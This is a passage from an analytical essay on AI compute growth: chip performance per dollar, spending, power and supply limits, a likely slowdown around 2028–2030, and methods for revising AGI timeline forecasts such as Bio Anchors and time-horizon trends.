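| Performance of each chip | 1.6-fold | Since 2015 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 2023–2025 |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4-fold | Current trend |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | 2020–2025 |
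| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6-fold | 2019 to early 2025 (historical) |
| Transistor density of Nvidia's leading chips | 1.2-fold | 2020–2024 (historical) |

Growth in training cost and growth in performance per dollar together explain nearly all the growth in training compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2. Because the rates multiply, logarithms show how much each contributes. The share that comes from better chips is

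ln(1.49) / ln(5) = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%

Older estimates, of 3.6-fold growth in compute and 1.35-fold improvement in chips, give almost the same share (0.30/1.28, or 23%).

If chips stopped improving but spending kept rising, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year, and a ten-fold increase would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4. If spending stopped rising but chips kept improving, a ten-fold increase would take almost six years.

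Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 among three physical factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, however. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *T* years achieves effective compute proportional to *T* × *g*^(−*T*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/ln(*g*). Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times, so *g* is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Runs were on course to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90%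 confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they will need more money to do so.

### If chips or spending stopped growing

Better chips matter more for the AI industry as a whole than for the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

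Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power by the 1.49-fold improvement in performance per dollar gives 1.68-fold growth in spending, which fits the 70% annual growth in the largest companies' capital spending. By this measure, better chips account for 44% of the growth in computing power.

Sales add to the stock of chips, so the stock can keep growing even if sales don't. The next table shows how many times larger the stock would become, starting from one built up by years of 2.5-fold growth in sales and assuming that no chips wear out.

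| What happens | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and spending both continue on trend | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| Chips stop improving | 2.0 | 6.5 | 19 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.9 | 5.2 | 13 |
| Chips stop improving and spending stays flat | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4 |

Flat spending would therefore slow growth sharply but not stop it, because companies would still buy many chips every year and the chips would keep improving. After five years, though, the stock would be less than a seventh as large as it would have been if the trend had continued.

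### Where better chips come from

The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar averages very uneven progress. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate covers only three years and one such switch, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a longer trend, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The longer trend is probably a safer guess for the next decade.

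The price of a chip includes its designer's profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charges its customers. Still, it suggests that stronger competition could bring a one-time drop in the price of computing without any advance in technology.

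According to Nvidia's published specifications, the B200, released in 2024, performs about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as the A100 of 2020. The gain comes from roughly twice the area of silicon, about twice as many transistors per square millimetre, and nearly twice the output per transistor. Transistor density thus took four years to double, rather than the two predicted by Moore's law, and provided only about a third of the improvement. Using more silicon also makes a chip more expensive, so it raises performance per dollar less than it raises speed.

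Designers have also gained speed by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 make a chip about eight times as fast. The 49% figure excludes these gains because Epoch AI adjusts for the number of bits. Total progress has therefore been faster than 49% a year for developers who switched to fewer bits. These gains can't continue for long, because two more halvings would leave a single bit in each number, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room left.

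Packaging, the way manufacturers join chips together, has become another source of progress. In I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows*, DIGITIMES analyst Tony Huang estimates that moving from 28nm, a manufacturing process from the early 2010s, to the new A16 process raises computing power for a given area about 80-fold. He puts the gain at about 320-fold with advanced packaging, which places processors and memory close together.

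### Physical limits

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Making a transistor *k* times smaller in each direction divides *C* and *V* by *k* and allows *f* to rise by a factor of *k*. Its power and area both fall by a factor of *k*², so a chip of the same size can hold *k*² times as many transistors without getting hotter.

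This ended when manufacturers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If *V* stays the same, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as before in a smaller space, and the chip overheats. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and built chips that do more calculations in parallel. AI benefited because most of the arithmetic in a neural network can run in parallel.

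Moving data is now often a bigger problem than doing arithmetic. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory, and sending bits along wires takes time and energy however small the transistors are. This is why AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that sits beside the processor. This memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

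Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a forecaster who counts only arithmetic operations may miss some of the improvement in hardware.

The most fundamental limit is Landauer's, the minimum energy it takes to erase one bit of information. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is here Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, and comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, has 208 billion transistors and runs at roughly 2 billion cycles per second. Suppose a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, which is only a guess. The energy per switch is then

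1,000 / (0.1 × 2.08 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

Leading chips use about 8,000 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. Their energy efficiency improves by about 40% each year, and at that rate they would take 27 years to reach that minimum.

Ordinary transistors will hit a limit long before then, because a switch that used so little energy would constantly flip at random, and a switch also needs energy to charge the wires connected to it. If the practical minimum is around 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is very uncertain, chips would reach it in nine or ten years at the current rate. Even then, designers could find ways to do the same calculation with fewer switches. Physics is a reason to expect slower improvement in the 2030s, but limits on electricity, factories and money are likely to matter sooner.

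### Electricity and chip supply

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems built from 2019 to early 2025. The leading systems' power needs had doubled every year. If that continued, the largest system in June 2030 would need two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and use 9 gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. The researchers thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, and expected power to be the main constraint.

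Since then, power use has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster than electrical capacity because chips have become more efficient. But efficiency has improved only about as fast as performance per dollar. A dollar spent on chips therefore still adds about as much to electricity demand as before, and demand will grow as long as spending does.

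Known construction plans suggest that the largest sites will grow more slowly than they have recently. The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much capacity in about 14 months, compared with four times at the recent pace. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so work has probably already started on most of those that will open by then. However, Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute and may be missing a larger site. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, which lets them draw power from more than one local grid.

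The main bottleneck in chip supply has shifted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies it as advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and perhaps high-bandwidth memory by late 2025. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies, the parts that do the calculations.

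AI companies can therefore get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but more packaging and memory will have to come from new production lines. If factories added no capacity and the number of AI chips grew 1.6-fold a year, AI's share of logic production would rise from 12% to 100% in about four and a half years, around 2030. Factories are adding some capacity, but a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to plan and build.

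The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs with manufacturing partners, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the new chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled.

### Why spending may slow around 2028 to 2030

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build much of the world's AI infrastructure. Analysts' forecasts of capital spending on AI for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

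The five companies' spending has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, has grown 23% a year. Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, spending would be nearly twice cash flow by late 2028 and more than three and a half times by late 2030. The companies would have to borrow the rest or sell shares, as they have already started to do. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that they had raised $255 billion by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

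Investors still seem willing to fund more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10-fold a year, while supply is growing three- to four-fold. But the sums are becoming very large even for successful companies. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so the $81 billion Anthropic raised by going public in November would pay for just over two of them.

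The leading AI companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20%, and their compute grows four-fold a year while the world's grows three-fold, they would use 40% of the world's AI compute by the middle of 2028 and 80% by late 2030. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry as a whole.

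Anthropic and OpenAI may run out of room to grow sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, but both companies' computing power is still growing faster than the industry's.

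If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year for the compute it buys annually to grow four-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. If spending instead grew at the current 70% a year, it would still reach almost $5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks the faster path would be possible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

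This is the main reason to expect a slowdown around 2028 to 2030, though the timing depends on how much spending investors will tolerate and how much AI earns. A company whose revenue rises ten-fold can justify far more spending than one whose revenue doubles. If investors lose confidence earlier, spending might fall instead of levelling off.

Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. It argued that investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, and that each round takes longer. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but they need about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre, and two to three for a very large one or its power plant. By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about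 a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

So far, investors have been less patient than this argument assumes, and have been willing to pay for the next round of computing power before knowing what the last one will earn. The argument is based on OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. The longer construction times are real, but companies can build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

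### Whether chips would stop improving too

These calculations treat chips and spending as separate, but Todd has argued in a forum discussion that they are connected, because chip sales pay for research into better chips. Keeping up the pace of improvement has taken ever more money and researchers. If spending on AI chips levelled off, so would the research budgets of companies such as Nvidia, and he thought efficiency gains might then drop to nearly zero.

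A simple model suggests a more gradual decline. It assumes that performance per dollar rises in proportion to all the money ever spent on chip research, and that annual spending has been growing by 50%. Total spending to date is then three times the latest year's budget, and performance per dollar also improves by 50% a year, close to the actual rate of 49%. If the budget now stays flat, the total grows to four times the annual budget, then five, then six, so the annual improvement falls to 33%, then 25%, then 20%. After five years chips would be 2.7 times as good per dollar, compared with 7.3 times if the actual rate had continued.

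The real decline could be slower. New chip technologies take many years to reach the market, so research that companies paid for during the boom would keep producing results afterward. Todd also acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might keep research on transistors growing. But each further improvement may be harder than it is in this model, especially as transistors approach their physical limits.

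The growth shown in the "spending stays flat" row of the earlier table is therefore probably too high, since it assumes that chips keep improving by 49% a year. With the declining rates from the simple model, the stock of computing power would grow about 7-fold in five years instead of 13-fold. A plateau in spending would slow growth by more than its direct effect on the number of chips companies can buy, whereas if Moore's law ended, companies could still buy more chips.

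## How to revise a forecast when growth in computing power slows

A slowdown in compute growth around 2028 to 2030 would probably delay AGI, but not every forecast needs the same revision. Some forecasts extend a trend in AI's abilities without considering its causes, while others start from compute and may already assume that its growth will slow. The size of the revision also depends on how far AI is from AGI when the slowdown begins, and on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without more chips.

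### The argument over OpenAI's compute trend

People in the movement argued about this after OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have produced about a 7-fold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier wording, which compared the trend with an 18-month doubling and a 12-fold increase, but the gap is very large either way. OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the time. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used it to argue that AGI might be near.

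Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved. If the improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. Compute use also couldn't keep growing that fast. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, and people to be disappointed by how far AI had come by then. He regarded this as the default reading, because in most fields people treat fast-rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research budgets have grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same.

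Suppose some measure of AI's performance had risen 16-fold, or four doublings, over those six years. Compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, so performance rose by about 0.22 doublings for each doubling of compute. A forecaster who thought compute had grown 8-fold, or three doublings, would put that figure at 1.33. If compute grows 8-fold over the next six years, performance will rise by 3 × 0.22 = 0.66 doublings, or about 1.6-fold. A forecaster who extended the performance trend would expect another 16-fold rise.

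In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that this correction applies only to forecasters who had not already accounted for growth in compute. The commenter based forecasts on a general sense of how quickly results were improving, and agreed that people who did so without knowing how fast compute was growing should give later dates.

Someone who thinks AGI requires a fixed amount of compute should even give an earlier date, since developers will reach that amount sooner. Garfinkel accepted the logic, but doubted that anyone could convincingly argue for a particular threshold, show that developers would reach it before growth slowed, and show that compute was nearly all that was missing. The 2019 forum post that started the discussion proposed a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, its estimate of how many a human brain performs in its first 18 years. The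 writer expected a training run of that size within five years. GPT-4 probably reached it in 2023, with about a hundred times GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, but was not AGI. The writer hadn't expected AGI to follow immediately, but the result supports Garfinkel's doubt about how much compute can achieve by itself.

Garfinkel was also right that the trend couldn't last. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) had already examined how long companies could afford it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Yet GPT-3 appeared during that slowdown. One possible reason, which Garfinkel had mentioned, is that OpenAI's data covered only the most expensive projects, and the compute available to a typical good researcher may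 matter more. A forecaster who pushed back their AGI date in 2018 because they expected the trend to end would have correctly predicted the slowdown in the largest training runs but underestimated AI progress over the next few years.

### Earlier corrections for slower chips

Others had tried to correct AGI forecasts for slower improvement in chips. In 2017, Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, started from estimates that matching a human brain would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour. He thought organisations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million. In the worst case, the price had to fall by a factor of 10,000. Each tenfold drop was taking 4 to 12 years, so the whole fall would take 16 to 48 years from 2015. With his middle estimates, however, the hardware was already affordable.

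The speed of chip progress could therefore change McCluskey's date by 32 years or not at all, depending on how far prices still had to fall. He allowed another 10 to 30 years for developers to learn to use the hardware, and thought AGI would most likely arrive in the mid to late 2030s. His median forecast was that shipments of AI chips would grow 15% a year, and he attributed much of Nvidia's faster growth to fads. The computing power of AI chips sold has since grown far faster than 15% a year.

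Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* disputed the assumption in Cotra's report, Bio Anchors, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for the next 50 years. Barnett noted that halving had recently taken three to four years, and found it hard to imagine engineers suddenly returning to a faster pace. He gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

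Another reason, from a reader who works in the chip industry, is that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory cost $17 billion in 2020, and at those rates a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. If chipmakers had to keep their spending at a constant share of the economy, performance per dollar, which now doubles every 3.5 years, might take about 20 years to double.

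These arguments concern the next 50 years, so they could still prove right. But so far, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. Another reader had suggested to Barnett that chips designed for AI would improve faster than computers in general for a few years, and perhaps for ten.

Slower improvement in chips would also have mattered less than one might expect. Suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the wait is 30 years, and having the price of computing halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5 adds about three years. If it grows 12-fold a year, which is closer to what happened, the wait is 11 years and the same slowdown adds about four months, because chips then account for a much smaller share of the growth.

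Scott Alexander got a similar impression from Cotra's spreadsheet in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. He assumed the slower fall in chip prices and slower economic growth, capped spending on a training run at 0.1% of national output instead of 1%, and changed the weights on the anchors. He also assumed faster progress in algorithms, which makes the forecast earlier. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

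Barnett, like Hobbhahn, mainly objected that Cotra's spread of dates was too narrow because she used a single value for each growth rate. He expected a corrected forecast to have a wider spread and later dates. A commenter replied that a wider spread also makes early AGI more likely. This effect turned out to matter more, because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts a more basic objection from the blogger nostalgebraist. He thought Cotra's complicated model amounted to assuming that Moore's law will continue, because if it does, there will eventually be enough compute for AGI. Cotra's spreadsheet gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing became about nine million times cheaper, 52% if it became about 900 times cheaper, and 34% if it never got cheaper. Cheaper computing therefore accounted for more than half of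 the 78%, but growing budgets and better algorithms also contributed a good deal.

Some readers found it absurd that the probability could depend so much on chips. Paul Christiano, who is married to Cotra, replied that one would expect these figures from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute. Each tenfold reduction in price adds about six percentage points to the probability. He also pointed out that a nine-million-fold range is a lot of uncertainty about chips, and that even this range hardly changes the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years.

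### From compute growth to time horizons

Bio Anchors includes compute growth as an input, so a forecaster can account for a slowdown by entering a lower rate. Forecasters who extend the trend in METR's time horizon have no such input to change, and Garfinkel's argument applies to them directly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built a model for adjusting time-horizon forecasts when compute growth slows.

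The model starts by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The three researchers don't specify the function *F*. Let *γ* be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *A* + growth of *C*)

"Growth" here means the logarithmic rate, so going from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves it.

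The second assumption concerns where better algorithms come from. The researchers borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas, and make experimental compute *E* its only input:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The number *λ* determines how much extra experiments help, and *β* determines how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

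growth of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If experimental compute grows quickly, the top of the fraction outpaces the bottom and algorithms improve faster and faster. This continues until *A*^*β* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*, after which algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate:

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Finally, suppose a company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that both grow at the same rate. Substituting this into the equation for the horizon gives

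growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that *γ* was constant too. If *γ* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The effect is this large because a slowdown in compute slows both the growth of training runs and the research that makes them more efficient.

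The researchers estimated *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. By one estimate, *λ*/*β* is about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, the horizon should grow 0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.9 times as fast as compute. That is close to OpenAI's record, in which the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

According to the model, if AI models share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, a graph of their horizons against compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its slope should be the same for every family. The researchers tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

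A common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, probably because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which wastes compute on the large ones. After the researchers adjusted for this, the common slope explained 95%. They call the evidence consistent with the model but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

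They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

### Why distant milestones move more

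The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. Suppose a milestone is *D* doublings away, each doubling takes *d* months on trend, and after *s* months growth falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by then,

wait = *s* + (*D* × *d* − *s*)/*f*

For example, suppose ten doublings remain and growth halves after 24 months. At seven months per doubling, the wait without a slowdown is 70 months. With the slowdown, 3.4 doublings happen in the first 24 months and the other 6.6 take 14 months each, so the wait is 116 months. At four months per doubling, six happen in the first 24 months and the last four take eight months each, so the wait rises only from 40 months to 56.

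| Doublings to go | 7 months each: trend | 7 months each: growth halves | 4 months each: trend | 4 months each: growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 49 | 74 | 28 | 32 |
| 10 | 70 | 116 | 40 | 56 |
| 15 | 105 | 186 | 60 | 96 |
| 25 | 175 | 326 | 100 | 176 |

When the growth rate of computing power halves, any part of the original wait that falls after the slowdown begins doubles. If the slowdown begins in 24 months, a milestone due in 28 months slips by four months and one due in 100 months slips by 76.

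If AI can do tasks that take a person one working week, four doublings of that length would bring it to tasks that take about four months, and ten doublings to tasks that take about 20 years. Nobody knows which of these lengths, if any, corresponds to AGI. Forecasters who think AGI needs only a few more doublings can nearly ignore a slowdown in 2028, but those who think it needs 15 or more should take it very seriously.

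This is also why the 2029 and 2033 dates, which assumed a seven-month doubling time, are already outdated. By late 2026 the 50% horizon was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On that trend it would reach a working month, about two doublings later, in mid-2027. The 80% horizon was about three hours in April 2026 and, at four months per doubling, would reach a month around March 2028. If compute growth slows in 2028, the seven-year delay shrinks to a few months at most, because nearly all the doublings will have happened before the slowdown starts.

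### Whether progress really depends on compute

The test on Llama and Qwen supports only the model's link between training compute and the horizon. It doesn't test the assumption that better algorithms come from experimental compute alone. That assumption has the larger effect on how much a slowdown matters, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Recent history counts against the horizon growing in strict proportion to compute. While the horizon doubled every seven months, it grew about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 10-fold a year, so strict proportionality would require compute to grow about 10-fold too. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling. Even if chips improve 1.5-fold per dollar each year, compute has grown only about 6-fold a year at Anthropic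 and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. The horizon's acceleration had begun before the model appeared. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, reported that horizons had risen about 6-fold in the nine months after METR published its first paper on them, a doubling every 3.5 months.

So something other than training and experimental compute has sped AI up. One candidate is test-time compute, which the model leaves out, and another may be AI's help with research. A one-time gain would bring AI closer to AGI without making it progress faster during a slowdown, but a continuing source of progress would partly offset the slowdown.

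Research on algorithms also supports the model. MIT FutureTech found that most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from methods that help more in larger training runs. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* infers that growth in compute may be driving much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 in one of 10²⁵.

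If the advantage of such a method grows smoothly in between, it multiplies by 1.9 with every tenfold increase in compute. While training compute grows 5-fold a year, the method appears to become 54% more efficient each year, even though nobody is improving it. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2-fold a year, the apparent gain immediately falls to 24%. Progress would therefore depend on compute even if researchers needed no experiments.

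Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests, however, that most software progress might come from better training data. Developers can filter and rewrite text without a larger training run, so this progress might continue through a slowdown, although preparing data also takes some compute. Epoch AI also warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress by nearly a factor of ten.

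Whitfill and his colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year is just as uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. It agrees with several other estimates of 3- to 4-fold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such figures measure different things and happen to be similar, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the estimate.

A forecaster can allow for this by guessing how much of algorithmic progress depends on compute. The next table shows a case in which training compute grows 5-fold a year, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, and compute growth halves after 24 months, with ten doublings to go.

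| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 116 months | 56 months |
| Half | 99 months | 50 months |
| None | 88 months | 46 months |
| No slowdown | 70 months | 40 months |

Even if algorithms improved independently of computing power, a slowdown in computing growth would still delay AGI, because training runs would grow more slowly. At the faster doubling time, the opposing views about what drives algorithmic progress give forecasts only ten months apart.

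Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and his colleagues did so and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If spending slowed, companies would probably also hire fewer people. The model assumes that AI won't do the research itself and improve its own algorithms without more chips, so its results hold only until that happens.

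The model also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts at once to slower growth in compute. This is roughly right while compute still grows quickly, but not if it almost stops growing. With flat experimental compute, algorithmic progress would fade gradually as ideas got harder to find. If *β* is 1, which is only a guess, algorithms that had been improving 3.5-fold a year would still be improving about 1.7-fold a year after one year and 1.2-fold a year after five. A complete plateau would therefore slow progress less at first than the model implies.

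The model's other simplification is to assume that chips will keep getting cheaper as fast as they did from 2018 to 2025. This makes it too optimistic because, if Todd is right, flat spending would slow the improvement of chips as well as research on algorithms.

Each further increase in compute may also lengthen the horizon by less than the last. When the researchers built this into their model, it fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the slowdown delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. AI reached that horizon in 2026, so this version looks too pessimistic. Returns could still diminish in larger training runs, and a forecaster who expects this should allow for more doublings of compute to reach a given horizon.

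### The yearly chance of AGI

Assuming a single number of doublings gives a single date, but most forecasters don't know how many doublings away AGI is. In his defence of Bio Anchors, Carl Shulman explained how a slowdown affects a spread of possible dates. If nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, each tenfold increase has some chance of being enough. The yearly chance of AGI is therefore high while companies are increasing compute quickly, because they pass many possible thresholds each year, and it drops once growth slows.

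Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives each of the next 16 tenfold increases in effective compute a 5% chance of producing AGI, and leaves the other 20% for AGI that needs even more compute or never comes. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If growth slows after 2030 to one tenfold increase every two years, the yearly chance falls to 2.5%, and if it slows to one every four years, to 1.25%.

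| Growth in effective compute after 2030 | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20% | 45% | 70% | 80% | 2036 |
| Halves | 20% | 33% | 45% | 70% | 2042 |
| Falls to a quarter | 20% | 26% | 33% | 45% | 2054 |

The slowdown moves the median by six or 18 years but doesn't change the chance of AGI by 2030. In the last row, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first four years and a 25% chance of arriving in the 20 years after that, so the forecast has a cluster of early dates followed by a long, thin tail. People who expect compute growth to slow can therefore reasonably worry about the next few years and still think AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050.

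The even spread across thresholds is an assumption. A forecaster impressed by recent models might put 15% on each of the next few tenfold increases and much less on later ones, in which case a slowdown after 2030 would change the forecast little. Others think AGI depends more on a new idea than on compute. In Yudkowsky's view, AGI keeps getting easier to build as people think of better methods, regardless of progress in chips. His yearly probability of AGI would drop much less in a slowdown, although Shulman would reply that people tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to try them.

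### A procedure for revising a forecast

A reader can combine these arguments into a correction for almost any forecast:

1. Find out whether the forecast already allows for slower growth. If it starts from compute, as Bio Anchors does, enter the new growth rate and stop there. If it extends a trend in horizons, benchmark scores or revenue, continue.
2. Estimate how many doublings remain, using several possible numbers with a probability for each.
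3. Choose a date for the slowdown and a new growth rate for compute, and divide the logarithm of the new rate by that of the old one. Going from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year leaves 80% of the growth, 2.5-fold leaves 57% and 1.5-fold leaves 25%.
4. Raise that fraction if some algorithmic progress would continue without more compute. If compute growth halves, for example, use about 60% when half of algorithmic progress depends on compute and 70% when none does.
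5. Calculate the wait for each number of doublings, with and without the slowdown.
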